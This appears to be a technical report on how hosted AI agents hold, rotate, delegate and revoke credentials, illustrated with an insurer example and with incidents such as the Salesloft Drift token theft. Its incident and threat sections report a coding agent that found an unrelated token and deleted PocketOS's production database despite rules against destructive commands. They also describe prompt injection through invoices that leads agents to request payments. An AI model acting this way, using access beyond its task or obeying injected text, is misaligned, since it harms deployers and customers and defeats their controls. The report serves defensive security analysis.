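Deployers replace secrets regularly as a precaution, and urgently if they suspect theft. At Anthropic and OpenAI, the deployer can update a secret in the vault without redefining the agent, but the companies differ in what happens to agents that are already working.

At Anthropic, running sessions get the new secret without a restart. *New in Claude Managed Agents*, Anthropic's post announcing environment variables in vaults, says a session will get the new value on its next call. The documentation says only that the runtime looks up credentials again "periodically", so a deployer that cancels the old key immediately after updating the vault may see a few failed requests.

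At OpenAI, replacing a credential in an environment variable affects only new sessions. An existing sandbox keeps the credential it started with, possibly for a long time, because OpenAI sends signals that keep connected sandboxes alive even while the agent waits for its next task.

Suppose the insurer replaces its archive key while 30 document agents are working. Updating the vault doesn't revoke the old key on either Anthropic's or OpenAI's runtime, so the insurer also has to cancel it at the archive. On Anthropic's runtime, it can update the vault, wait briefly and then cancel the old key. On OpenAI's, it has to start new sessions before cancelling the old key, or all 30 agents will lose access in the middle of a claim. If someone has stolen the key, waiting is dangerous, so the insurer might well choose the interruption.

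Some changes require a new credential. OpenAI doesn't let deployers edit the approved hosts of an existing credential, so an insurer whose archive moved to a new address would have to register the key again. Anthropic locks the name of the environment variable and the address of an MCP server. It does let deployers change where substitution happens, and a switch from "headers and body" to "headers only" also applies to running sessions.

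### Identities that the cloud creates by default

A hosted agent may also have credentials that the deployer never registered. Cloud platforms give each running program an identity so that the program can write logs, store files and call other services on the same cloud. If the deployer doesn't choose an identity, the platform may supply a default.

According to Google Cloud's *Set up the environment*, agents on Google's Agent Runtime platform (formerly Vertex AI Agent Engine) run by default under an account that Google manages. Google calls this account a "service agent", although it isn't an AI agent. Agents in the same project share it unless the customer chooses to run them under its own account.

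In March 2026, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, showed in *Double Agents* how much the default account could access. The researchers built an agent with a malicious tool and deployed it in their own project. The tool contacted Google's metadata service, an internal address where programs can get the credentials of the account they run under, and got the default account's access token.

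The token in the customer's agent let the researchers list and read everything in Cloud Storage for the customer's project, whatever the agent's job was. It also let them download Google's private software images, which ordinary customer accounts couldn't open.

The token's OAuth scopes were also very broad. They included Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Drive, and the customer couldn't edit them. But to read anyone's email, the account would also have needed a separate permission, which Google doesn't grant by default. Unit 42 calls this requirement an effective barrier but still regards the scopes as a latent risk.

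In response, Google revised its documentation to explain which accounts and resources the platform uses. It recommended that customers supply their own account with only the permissions the agent needs. It also confirmed that other controls prevent the default account from altering Google's production images, so an attacker couldn't tamper with other customers' agents that way. Google has since changed the deployment process, and Unit 42 notes that its original code may no longer work.

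Two months earlier, Google had been less receptive when Shparaga and Hasson (2026) reported another way to take over the same default account, described in *Double Agent*. Google told them that its services were "working as intended", though it passed the report to its product team.

Google's position is partly reasonable. An agent needs some identity to run, and customers can inspect the default account's roles and remove them. Unit 42 also wrote the malicious agent itself, so its experiment shows what hostile code could reach, not how easily an outsider could get such code into an agent. But agents often include skills and tools from strangers. A customer also has little reason to suspect that an agent built to answer questions can read every stored file, and better documentation helps only if the customer reads it.

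Google now offers a stronger alternative called Agent Identity. Each agent gets its own identity and a certificate that lasts 24 hours. Google Cloud ties the agent's access tokens to that certificate, so a thief who copies a token can't use it from another machine. The agent starts with basic access, such as to its own logs, sessions and memories, and the customer grants anything further.

This would have made Unit 42's attack much less useful, though a malicious tool could still send requests from inside the runtime. Customers also have to select this option when they create the agent, according to Google Cloud's *Use Agent Identity with Agent Runtime*. They can turn off the token protection for agents that need to share tokens, but Google strongly discourages this.

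In April 2026, Unit 42 reported a similar problem in an AWS toolkit that helps developers deploy agents quickly. The toolkit automatically created a role for the agent with permissions across the customer's whole AWS account. One compromised agent could download the software images of all the others. In one of these images, the researchers found the identifier of another agent's memory, the only other thing an attacker would need to read or alter that agent's stored conversations. The role also let any agent start any other agent, including one with greater privileges.

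AWS told the researchers that these roles "should never be used in a production system" and added a warning to its documentation. The roles are in the customer's own account, so the customer can see and replace them.

The insurer could therefore put every key it owns in a vault and still leave its document agent with broad access to its cloud account. The vault doesn't show which identity the agents run under or what that identity can do, so the insurer would have to look up both to discover this access.

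## What happens to authority when one agent passes work to another?

When the insurer's coordinator reads a new claim, it sends a request to the document agent for the repair invoice and later sends one to the payment agent to pay it. Each request is a delegation, because the coordinator gives another agent authority to act for the insurer. The insurer wants each agent to get only the authority it needs for that claim. Whether this happens depends on how the agent gets its credentials, and there are four main arrangements.

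| Arrangement | Where the receiving agent gets its access | What limits the access |
|---|---|---|
| Shared session | Credentials attached to the whole session | Each agent's definition and the credentials' scope |
| Forwarded token | A copy of the sending agent's token | The original token's scope |
| Token exchange | A new token from an authorization server | The scope that the server grants |
| Separate credentials | Credentials the agent already has | Its own permissions and any checks it makes on the request |

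### Sharing a session's credentials

A session on Anthropic's hosted runtime can contain several agents, each with its own thread. According to Anthropic, the session's vault credentials apply to every thread, but an agent can use them to authenticate to an MCP server only if its own definition declares that server.

The insurer could therefore attach one vault to a session with both the coordinator and the document agent. If only the coordinator's definition listed the mail server, the document agent couldn't connect to it with the handler's token. But the insurer sets this limit when it defines the agents, and it stays the same for every claim. The document agent would have the same access to the archive whether it needed one invoice or a hundred.

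The condition covers MCP servers, but Anthropic's vault guide gives no similar condition for secrets in environment variables. A cautious deployer would therefore assume that every agent in the session can use those secrets.

Sharing works reasonably well for agents that have the same owner and similar jobs. It doesn't help the coordinator delegate to the payment agent, which runs on another company's servers.

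### Forwarding a token

The coordinator could instead attach its own token to the message it sends. With a bearer token, this takes almost no setup.

Suppose the coordinator has a token for reading and changing files in the archive. It forwards the token to the document agent with a request to read one invoice. The token still lets the document agent read and change every file the coordinator can. The archive receives a valid token and has no way to check what the coordinator asked for. The document agent also keeps its copy after finishing the job, and the copy works until the token expires or someone revokes it.

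Proof of possession would prevent this kind of forwarding, because the document agent wouldn't have the coordinator's private key. The coordinator would then need another way to delegate.

### Exchanging a token for a narrower one

OAuth has a standard method for this. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) describes how a program can send one token to an authorization server and get a different one back. The request includes a subject token, which identifies the person or program the work is for. It can also name the required service and scope, and include an actor token, which identifies whoever will do the work.

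The new token can express either impersonation or delegation. With impersonation, it names only the claims handler, so the archive can't distinguish the agent from her. A delegation token also names the agent, so the archive can apply different rules to the agent.

Suppose the insurer's archive accepted tokens from the insurer's identity provider instead of a static API key. The coordinator would send the document agent a task and a token with these contents, which OAuth calls claims:

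```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.insurer.example",
  "sub": "claims-handler-27",
  "aud": "https://documents.insurer.example",
  "exp": 1796468400,
  "scope": "invoices.read invoices.write",
  "act": { "sub": "coordinator" },
  "may_act": { "sub": "document-agent" }
}
```

The issuer (`iss`) is the insurer's identity provider, and the subject (`sub`) is the claims handler. The audience (`aud`) is the document agent, the service that should accept the token. The `act` claim identifies the coordinator as the current actor, and `may_act` permits the document agent to take over that role. The expiry time (`exp`) is in seconds since 1970.

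The exchange then goes like this:

1. The document agent sends this token to the authorization server as the subject token, with an actor token that proves its own identity. It asks for permission to read invoices in the archive.
2. The server validates both tokens and checks the insurer's policy, including whether the document agent may act for the handler.
3. The server issues a new token for the archive.
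4. The document agent presents the new token to the archive and gets the invoice.

The new token contains these claims:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.insurer.example",
  "sub": "claims-handler-27",
  "aud": "https://archive.example",
  "exp": 1796465700,
  "scope": "invoices.read",
  "act": {
    "sub": "document-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "coordinator" }
  }
}
```

The document agent can now read invoices but can't change them. The nested `act` claim records that the work came through the coordinator. Jones and colleagues make earlier actors "informational only", though, so the archive has to decide whether to grant access using only the main claims and the current actor.

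The standard doesn't guarantee that the new token will be narrower. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) points out that a program may request and receive wider scopes than an earlier agent in the chain had. If the document agent asked for permission to delete files, whether it received that permission would depend on how the insurer had configured its authorization server.

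The exchange also leaves the old token valid and doesn't link it closely to the new one. If the insurer revoked the coordinator's token, the document agent's token might keep working. Some systems pass revocations along, but the standard doesn't require it. This is a good reason to keep exchanged tokens short-lived. The one in Jones and colleagues' main example lasts a minute.

### Narrowing authority at every step

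Security researchers use the term attenuation for a rule that each delegation can keep authority the same or reduce it, but never increase it. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, defines the authority of each agent in a chain as the intersection of what the previous party had and what the agent's own role permits:

S(pᵢ) = S(pᵢ₋₁) ⊓ S_role(pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the agent at step i and S is its scope. The scope contains the resources, types of action and classes of data that the agent may use, and an agent keeps only those that appear in both sets. The scope also lists forbidden combinations, such as reading confidential files and then sending outside email. These bans accumulate along the chain, so no later agent can remove one.

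With payment limits, the intersection is simply the lower of the two limits. Suppose a repairer has sent the insurer an invoice for €1,200:

| Step | Limit and payees permitted at this step alone | Authority that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Claims handler | €10,000; policyholders and approved repairers | €10,000; policyholders and approved repairers |
| Coordinator | €5,000; approved repairers | €5,000; approved repairers |
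| Request for this claim | €1,200; the repairer on the invoice | €1,200; that repairer |
| Payment agent | €50,000; any account | €1,200; that repairer |

The payment agent needs a high limit because it also settles large claims, but for this claim it can pay only €1,200 to one company.

If the coordinator forwarded its own bearer token instead, the payment agent could pay €5,000 to any approved repairer. The €1,200 limit would appear only in the coordinator's message, which a service that checks the token wouldn't read. The intersection takes effect only if someone calculates it and puts the result where the service that releases the money will check it.

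A limit on each payment also doesn't prevent the agent from making the same payment ten times. Muruaga therefore adds budgets for the whole chain and requires each agent to count what earlier agents have already spent against them. If the handler may spend €10,000 a day and has €3,000 left, the payment agent starts with at most €3,000. If two agents can pay at the same time, they need a shared counter, or each could spend the same €3,000.

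Muruaga proves that a compromised agent's reach can't grow along such a chain, and he tested an implementation on 99 chains of two to eight steps. The proof assumes that trusted infrastructure calculates the scopes and budgets. His design relies on other software to check the details of individual tool calls, so the insurer would need a separate check on the amount and payee.

*AGENTCAP* (2026) builds the narrowing of authority into the tokens themselves. An agent that delegates work signs a child token, and the system treats any request to widen authority as malformed. The verifier works from the last token in the chain to the first, checking each token's signature, how it narrows authority and whether it has been revoked. Revoking the coordinator's token would therefore invalidate every token derived from it, which ordinary token exchange doesn't guarantee.

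These checks are easy to get wrong. *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska, 2026) describes a prototype in which a client, a patient's agent, a hospital's agent and an insurer's agent handle a medical reimbursement. The prototype rejected 14 of 15 attempted attacks. The 15 attempts included impersonating a sender, replaying old requests and changing the amount.

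The remaining attack expanded the hospital agent's scope to include approving reimbursements. The software checked that the right agents appeared in the right order but didn't compare their permissions. Donno and colleagues ran this test on one component in isolation, and an outsider without the system's secret key couldn't have used the attack against the whole prototype.

The next test used a dishonest hospital agent that did have the key. The hospital agent raised the authorized limit from €120 to €9,000, and its request passed the insurance agent's checks. The agents used the same secret key to make and check the code that protected the authorization, so any agent that could check a code could also make a new one. With a public-key signature, only the agent that first granted the authority could sign it, and the others could only verify it.

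### The confused deputy

In the insurer's system, the payment agent doesn't need a bank credential from the coordinator because the payment firm has its own. The payment agent can therefore move money for someone who has no access to the bank, if that person can get a request to the agent.

Someone who lacks the authority to do something can induce a program that has it, the "deputy," to act for them. Security researchers have called this the confused deputy problem since 1988. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026) describes how it could happen with invoices. A user asks an agent to summarize the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains text requesting a payment. The agent passes the request to a finance agent without mentioning that its own task was read-only. The finance agent's tool has a valid credential, so the payment goes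 through.

The service at the end of the chain can verify who called it, but it can't detect that a stranger's email prompted the payment. Surapani and colleagues explain why this problem is harder with language models than with ordinary programs. The attacker's request arrives as text within a document rather than as a separate command, the model responds to it probabilistically, and the authority is spread over several people, companies and agents.

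If the payment agent only checks that a request comes from the insurer's coordinator, it will pay whatever the coordinator can be tricked into requesting. The payment agent would be safer if it required proof of the narrowed authority for the claim and checked it before using the bank key. A request to pay €9,000 to an unknown account would then fail.

This defence depends on where the limit comes from. If the coordinator copies the payee and the amount from a forged invoice, the attacker has effectively written the limit, and the payment will pass every later check. So the insurer should take the permitted payees from its own list of approved repairers, which an outsider can't edit by sending an email. Even then, a dishonest repairer on the list could inflate an invoice.

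Surapani and colleagues recommend matching controls to the risk of each action. Agents could use narrow tokens for low-risk reading, while payments and deletions would go back to a person or policy for approval.

### Pausing a task to ask for authorization

An agent may discover partway through a task that it needs approval. Agent2Agent (A2A), an open protocol for agents that can't see each other's internal workings, has a procedure for this. Version 1.0 came out in March 2026.

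Suppose the payment agent needs approval for any payment over €4,000 and the coordinator asks it to pay €4,800. Under the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, the payment agent changes the task's state to `TASK_STATE_AUTH_REQUIRED` and explains what it needs. The coordinator can then negotiate, refuse, supply the authorization itself or ask someone else for it. If the coordinator is working for another agent, it can pause its own task in the same way. The request for authorization can pass up a chain of paused tasks until it reaches a person.

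The payment agent should receive any resulting credential directly, through a secure channel outside the A2A conversation. The specification lets agents agree to send credentials through the conversation instead, but warns that this can expose the credentials to every agent in the chain. It recommends making credentials usable only by the agent that requested them, and encrypting sensitive ones. Some products put credentials in the messages. The integration software company MuleSoft documents a policy that reads an access token from the A2A message and pauses the task if it finds none.

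Version 1.0 of A2A doesn't define what the approval permits. If the claims handler approves the €4,800 payment, the payment firm could treat this as permission for one payment, every payment on the claim, or all payments until a token expires. The protocol also has no standard way for her to withdraw the permission. The coordinator can ask the payment agent to cancel the task, but A2A doesn't guarantee that the cancellation will succeed.

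A newer working draft, quoted in AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control*, explicitly leaves the permission's scope, validity and revocation to the agent's implementation, the credential issuer or an extension. The draft also warns agents not to treat the pause itself as authorization, or to assume that a credential for one step covers later messages in the same task.

AGNTCY, an open project that develops identity software for agents, points out that an A2A request has no field that names the operation it asks for. The receiving agent has to work this out from the text, so security software between the two agents has no standard field to compare with a payment limit. AGNTCY proposes an extension in which the sender declares the operation in advance. The receiving agent could use the declaration only to narrow what the sender was already allowed to do, since otherwise a sender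 could claim authority it didn't have.

Neither the extension nor a standard format for single-task permission exists yet. In May 2026, the A2A project began work on its own experimental extension, the *OID4VP In-Task Authorization Extension* (A2A Project, 2026). AGNTCY's project would benefit if others adopted its approach, but anyone can confirm the gaps by reading the protocol.

### Can a broker contain a hijacked agent?

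In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) assume that an attacker controls everything the model writes and ask how much damage the agent can do. They consider four threats: the confused deputy, a stolen token, an agent that gains permissions beyond its task, and a compromised sub-agent with more authority than it needs. Both authors work for VotalAI, which sells LLM Shield, a security product built on the same principles.

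They first built a simple agent system that passes one broad bearer token to every agent and lets the model decide which actions to allow. All four attacks succeeded, which was almost inevitable because the system had no other protection. The result therefore matters only if real frameworks work the same way.

Dantuluri and Sundi examined three agent frameworks and the authorization specification for MCP. They ran LangGraph with a scripted agent in place of a model and inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen. None of the three had built-in protection against any of the four threats, though developers can add the missing controls. The researchers acknowledge that none of the frameworks is presented as an authorization system. MCP's specification partly limits the use of stolen tokens by tying each token to one server, but it doesn't narrow authority as agents delegate to one another.

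They propose a broker, a program that sits between the agents and their tools. When one agent delegates a subtask to another, the broker issues a short-lived token that covers only that subtask and works only with the receiving agent's workload identity. The broker then checks every tool call and records the chain of delegation. Only the broker has the signing key, so an agent in the middle of the chain can't rewrite a limit as the hospital agent did.

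| Test | Result with the broker |
|---|---|
| The four threats | Blocked all four |
| Direct attacks on the broker's design | Resisted all 11 |
| Random and altered tokens | Accepted none of 200,000 |
| Actions open to a compromised sub-agent, over 2,000 simulated delegations | 1.5 on average, compared with 8,100 under a shared bearer token |
| Time for each authorization | About 2.6 millionths of a second |

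The useful finding is that the sub-agent's reach depended on its task rather than on the size of the system. The figure of 8,100 is just the number of actions in the simulation, so a larger simulation would have shown a larger contrast. Any sound signature scheme should reject 200,000 bad tokens, so that result is less impressive than it sounds.

The experiments didn't include a live model, and the researchers haven't connected the broker to the frameworks they examined or released its code. As they expected, a stolen token worked when the attacker could also present the victim's workload identity. The broker checks each action as a pair of a tool and a resource. It would stop a hijacked document agent from calling the payment tool, but a payment agent with permission to use that tool could still pay the wrong account unless the rules specified the payee.

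### Failures without an attacker

Most of the examples so far involve a malicious instruction or a dishonest agent. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Tallam, 2026) argues that permissions can become incorrect even if models never fall for malicious instructions. A system still has to keep permissions correct while agents delegate tasks, retrieve data and combine the results.

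Tallam divides this into three problems. Transitive delegation concerns how much authority passes down a chain of agents, and attenuation addresses it. Aggregation inference arises when an agent combines pieces of information that a user is allowed to see separately, and the combination reveals something the user shouldn't know. Temporal validity concerns permissions that change while the agents are working.

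Narrower tokens don't solve the aggregation problem, because each agent may have permission for everything it reads. A system can forbid certain combinations or record which sources contributed to an answer, but Tallam considers the general problem unsolved.

Withholding information can also cause trouble. In one of Tallam's examples, an analyst asks for a summary of liabilities that could affect a company's valuation. An important memo is in a restricted workspace that the retrieval agent can't open. The summary should leave the memo out, but it would badly mislead the analyst if it looked complete.

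Permissions can change while agents are working, so the deployer has to choose when the system checks them. Suppose the insurer suspends a repairer while a claim is in progress. If the system checked permissions only at the start, it will still pay the repairer. If it checks before each action, it will stop the payment but may leave the claim half-finished. A check just before the final report would be too late, because the system would already have paid.

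Expiry times offer limited protection because a fast agent can make many requests before a token expires. If services keep accepting a revoked token for five minutes, an agent that makes ten requests a second could make 3,000 more. Tallam favours checking at each access, and cites a proposal by Parakhin to limit how many times an agent can use a permission before it is checked again. With a limit of 20 uses, the agent could make at most 20 further requests, however fast it worked.

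Tallam, who works at Kamiwaza AI, also describes bugs in a commercial AI platform. In one case, the software failed to connect a user's session to a workspace and silently gave the session global scope instead. In another, it reported that the connection had succeeded when it hadn't. The engineers fixed the first bug by making requests fail if the connection failed.

These cases are believable examples of how ordinary error handling can widen access, but they come from one platform, and we can't infer from them how often this happens. They also involve a user's connection to a workspace, so they are only indirect evidence about agents delegating to other agents. Tallam lists seven requirements rather than a finished design, including a separate identity for each agent, explicit limits on delegation and a way to find every result of an unauthorized access.

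### Where the standards stand

Token exchange is a finished standard, but it doesn't specify how to verify a long chain of agents or how to ensure that every step narrows authority. Dantuluri and Sundi checked nine existing standards and technologies against their eight requirements and found that none met them all. Methods exist for narrowing a token, binding it to a workload and limiting its lifetime, but Dantuluri and Sundi found no standard that combines these methods at each handover between agents.

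Several proposals are Internet-Drafts, working documents that expire after six months unless someone replaces them. Anyone can submit one to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the OAuth standards, so a draft's publication doesn't mean the IETF has endorsed it.

*Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) proposes six ways to preserve and check the chain of actors. They differ partly in how much of the chain a service can see, because a company may want to prove that a request is legitimate without revealing every agent involved. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) addresses the more basic problem that different types of OAuth tokens have no consistent way to represent the actor.

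Both drafts mainly concern who took part. The IETF's *OAuth2.0 Ext. for Multi-Agent Collab* (2026) also limits how much each agent may do. It sets a maximum authority for a group of agents working on a task, including a maximum number of accesses, and no agent's token can exceed that limit.

These proposals are still changing. The April version of McGuinness's profile expired on November 1, 2026, and the June version of Prasad and colleagues' draft expires on December 17. Authors can submit new versions, so a draft can expire without being abandoned. NIST's project on agent identity is also in progress.

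Researchers broadly favour narrowing authority at each step, but Surapani and colleagues describe this as a shared intuition among a few early sources, not a settled consensus. Describing the task may be the hardest part. Software can easily compare €1,200 with €5,000, but a request to "settle this claim" doesn't specify which files the agent may read, whom it may pay or when its authority should end.

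The insurer can already use token exchange among its own agents and configure its authorization server to refuse wider scopes. For the payment agent, the insurer would have to agree with the payment firm on a format for the limits, and the payment firm would have to write code to enforce them.

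## Why can the deployer not govern credential use alone?

The insurer's €1,200 limit binds the payment agent only if the payment firm writes code to enforce it. The insurer also depends on other companies for the two agents it regards as its own, although it makes several decisions about them that nobody else can.

### What the deployer controls

The insurer has five main ways to influence how its agents use credentials:

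- It chooses its suppliers, and can refuse to sign with an archive that sells only unrestricted keys.
- It decides how much access to request, at least for software that it registers itself.
- It attaches credentials to sessions and can restrict the tools that use them. In one of OpenAI's examples, an agent that looks for software bugs connects to GitHub but can only search for issues and read them.
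- It can require a person to approve certain actions, such as payments above a set amount.
- It can stop an agent, cancel its session or withdraw its access.

Approval and shutdown can both fail. Reviewers may start clicking "allow" without reading the requests. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), which the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, suggests testing for this by slipping known-bad requests into the queue and counting how many the reviewers catch. If the insurer shuts down an agent but nothing passes the signal on to the sub-agents it started, they continue without supervision. Reid and colleagues recommend building that signal in and giving every agent a time limit in case the signal fails.

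Together these powers give the insurer something like a veto, because its agents can't open an archive if it never buys the key. Guaranteeing that the agents use a key only as intended is much harder than withholding it.

### What happens after the deployer attaches a credential

Suppose the insurer wants its document agent to read one repair invoice and its coordinator to get that invoice paid. The insurer has attached the archive key and approved the archive's address, but several other parties also affect what happens.

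The archive decides what the key permits, and it doesn't offer one that can only read a single invoice.

The software vendor wrote the code that builds the request. If a bug makes the document agent ask for a whole folder, the archive will send the whole folder. The insurer can test the version it installs, but it has to repeat the tests whenever the vendor releases an update.

The runtime provider decides which rules its customers can set. Its proxy checks that a request is going to an approved address and then attaches the key. If the provider doesn't offer a rule such as "attach this key only to requests that read invoices", the insurer can't add one to the proxy.

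The model chooses which tool to call and what values to pass to it. The insurer can instruct the model to open only the invoice for the current claim, but that instruction is just text in the model's context, and a hidden instruction in an invoice may override it. The payment agent then handles the coordinator's request under rules set by the payment agent's builder, on servers that the insurer doesn't run.

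The insurer can avoid an unwanted action even if some of these parties behave badly. If the document agent tries to delete a file, the insurer's tool list, the vendor's code or the archive might block the attempt. But a check works only on requests that pass through it. Someone with a copy of the archive key can contact the archive directly, bypassing the insurer's tools and the runtime's proxy. Only the archive receives every request made with the key, so only the archive can enforce a limit on all of them.

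The insurer could build its own gateway that holds the key and forwards only requests to read invoices. A hijacked agent could then no longer use the key to delete anything. But the key would still give access to the whole archive, and anyone who copied it could bypass the gateway.

### PocketOS and the token in the wrong file

An agent bypassed its deployer's safeguards in much this way in April 2026. PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental businesses, kept its database with Railway, a hosting company. One of PocketOS's developers was using Cursor, a coding agent, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as the model. The AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm involving AI, dates the incident to April 24 and lists PocketOS as the deployer.

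In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the company's founder, Jer Crane, says the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. It ran into a credential that didn't match and decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. It searched for a token that would let it do this and found one in a file unrelated to its task. It then used the token to send Railway a single request that deleted the live database, and the whole thing took nine seconds.

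PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains. Crane writes that Railway's process included no warning that the token could also delete databases, and that he would never have stored it if he had known. The next morning, people arrived to collect rental cars from businesses that had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and began rebuilding the rest from payment records, calendars and emails.

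In Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab confirms that the agent found the token on the user's own machine, and that Railway's interface carried out the request as it would have for any other program with a valid token. Railway later recovered all the data.

The two accounts conflict over whether PocketOS could have used a safer token. Crane claims that every Railway token has full access and that customers had asked for narrower ones for years. Abdelwahab replies that customers could already limit a token to one workspace, one project or one environment within a project, and that outside applications could use OAuth with more detailed permissions. He concedes that the process for creating a token didn't make these options obvious and that the easiest path produced a token with more access than the work required.

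Both may be partly right. A token limited to the staging environment should have protected the live database. But Abdelwahab describes the workspace and project tokens by how much of an account they cover, not by which operations they allow, and he doesn't mention a token that could only manage domains. If PocketOS needed to change its live service's domains, a project token might still have been able to delete the database.

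Railway was best placed to limit the damage. Its dashboard already gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion, but its programming interface deleted the volume at once. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced a week later that the interface now has the same 48-hour delay. PocketOS could not have made this change, which protects every customer from the same mistake, including those who store their tokens carelessly.

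PocketOS did make mistakes that it could have avoided. It left a powerful token where a coding agent could read it, and it had no recent backup that it could restore without Railway's help. Crane also relies heavily on the agent's written "confession", which lists the rules it broke, but a model's explanation after the event is poor evidence of why it acted. The confession does confirm that the agent had been given written rules against destructive commands, and those rules didn't stop it.

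Crane wrote as an angry customer before Railway had recovered the data, and Abdelwahab was defending his employer's product. But they agree that the agent found a token nobody had given it for the task, that the token had far more scope than its purpose required, and that the service deleted the volume immediately. Only one agent was involved, so the case doesn't show what happens when agents delegate. A multi-agent system would give more agents the chance to find such a token.

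### Permission can narrow while exposure grows

When one agent delegates to another, the deployer can reduce what the next agent may do, as the earlier example of attenuation showed. But exposure, the chance that a secret leaks, rises with each additional party that holds a copy, because a thief could steal the secret from any of them.

A simple calculation gives a sense of the size of this effect. Suppose each of *n* holders has a probability *p* of leaking the secret in a given year, and that their leaks are independent. The chance that none of them leaks it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one does is:

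P(at least one leak) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If five holders each have an independent 2% chance of leaking a secret, the chance that at least one leaks it is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6%. The 2% is invented, since nobody has good data on how often holders leak secrets.

| Holders of the same secret | Chance of at least one leak in a year |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% |
| 2 | 4.0% |
| 5 | 9.6% |
| 10 | 18.3% |

Suppose the insurer is one of the five holders and protects its own copy perfectly. The risk falls only from 9.6% to 7.8%, because the other four are as likely to leak the key as before. Removing two holders instead would lower the risk to 5.9%. If five holders keep the same key for five years, the chance of at least one leak rises to about 40%.

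Real holders aren't independent, because two suppliers may store their secrets with the same cloud company, where one break-in would expose both copies. For a single secret, this overlap lowers the chance of at least one leak, which could range from 2% (if all five holders always leak together) to 10% (if no two ever do). But it makes bad years worse for a company that has given the same suppliers many secrets, because all of them may leak at once.

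The risk from a leaked credential is what it permits multiplied by how many parties hold it. A token that can read one invoice for ten minutes does little harm if it leaks, even if ten companies had copies, whereas a leaked archive key exposes every file even if only two companies had it. Token exchange reduces both factors, because each agent gets a different token with fewer permissions and doesn't have to copy another agent's. Forwarding a bearer token is the worst arrangement, because the number of holders grows while the permissions stay the same.

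### Deleting a secret doesn't revoke it

If a secret leaks, the deployer needs to make it stop working. Deleting it from the vault removes only one copy. OpenAI warns that deleting a stored credential does not revoke the original token or stop a running session. The customer's own application has to revoke the token and end the session.

Anthropic lets customers archive or delete a vault. Archiving purges the secrets but keeps the records for auditing, while deletion removes both. After a suspected theft, archiving is the better choice because investigators may want to know which credentials the vault contained.

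The effect on agents that are already working is less clear. Anthropic states that once a customer archives a vault, future sessions that refer to it fail but "running sessions continue". It also says that archiving or deleting a credential takes effect in running sessions without a restart, through the same periodic lookups that deliver a new secret. Both statements can be true if a session continues but loses the credential at the next lookup. A cautious deployer would assume that its agents can keep using the credential for a while after the vault is archived.

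Neither action reaches the service that accepts the credential. Suppose the insurer learns on a Monday morning that someone has copied its archive key. It has several separate jobs:

1. It cancels the key at the archive, which is the only step that stops the thief.
2. It cancels the running sessions, in case a hidden instruction has already hijacked one of the agents.
3. It removes the old key from the vault and stores a new one.
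4. It checks whether anyone used the stolen key to create other access, such as a second key or a new user account, because cancelling the first key may leave these in place.

The insurer can cancel a stolen key itself only if the archive lets customers do so. If customers have to ask the archive's support staff to cancel it, the thief keeps access until the staff respond.

An agent that checks its authority only at the start of a task can miss a later change, and the result is harder to undo when another company is involved. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a company authorises a procurement agent to spend up to $20,000 on server hardware, then corrects the limit to $10,000 while the agent is still negotiating with a supplier's agent. The agent doesn't check again and agrees to a deal above $10,000. The company can't cancel the purchase by changing its own settings, so it has to use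 the marketplace's dispute process.

### The theft of Drift's tokens

In August 2025, attackers used stolen OAuth tokens to copy data from hundreds of companies' accounts at Salesforce, which stores customer records. They had taken the tokens from Salesloft, a sales software company whose AI chat agent, Drift, answered visitors on its customers' websites. Many of these customers had connected Drift to Salesforce, and Salesloft held the tokens for those connections.

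In the insurer example's terms, each company was a deployer, Salesloft was both builder and runtime provider, and Salesforce was the resource service. Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft* quotes Salesloft's explanation of the theft. The attackers got into Salesloft's GitHub account, where it stored code, and were active there between March and June. They then entered Drift's AWS cloud environment and took the tokens that connected Drift to its customers' other services.

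*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives Google's account of what the attackers did next. Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company that used Drift, published a detailed timeline of its own case.

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| August 8 | The attackers start using stolen tokens at Salesforce customers |
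| August 12 | They log in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account |
| August 17 | They copy the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes |
| August 20 | Salesloft and Salesforce revoke all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens |
| August 23 | Salesloft and Salesforce notify Cloudflare |
| August 25 | Cloudflare disables the Drift user account and revokes its client ID and secrets |
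| August 28 | Google confirms that the attackers also took tokens for Drift's email connection |

Salesloft was the first of these companies to report a problem publicly. In a notice on August 20, it said it had detected a security issue in Drift and asked customers to reconnect the application. Krebs on Security (2025) points out that the notice didn't mention that someone had already stolen tokens. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

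The companies that held or accepted the tokens also did most of the revoking. Salesloft and Salesforce together cancelled the Salesforce tokens. Google cancelled the tokens that Drift used to read email in Google Workspace, after finding that the attackers had used them to access a very small number of accounts. Salesloft's *Salesforce Integrations* (2025) reports that Salesforce also chose to disable every Salesloft integration for a time. Salesloft's customers lost those connections whether they wanted to or not, and Salesloft advised them to move their data by importing files instead.

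The deployers could have revoked the tokens themselves, and some did as soon as they knew. Workday, which makes software for personnel and finance departments, learned of the problem on August 23, then disconnected the application and invalidated Drift's tokens. Cloudflare could have done the same at any point, but it didn't learn of the theft until six days after the attackers had finished copying its data.

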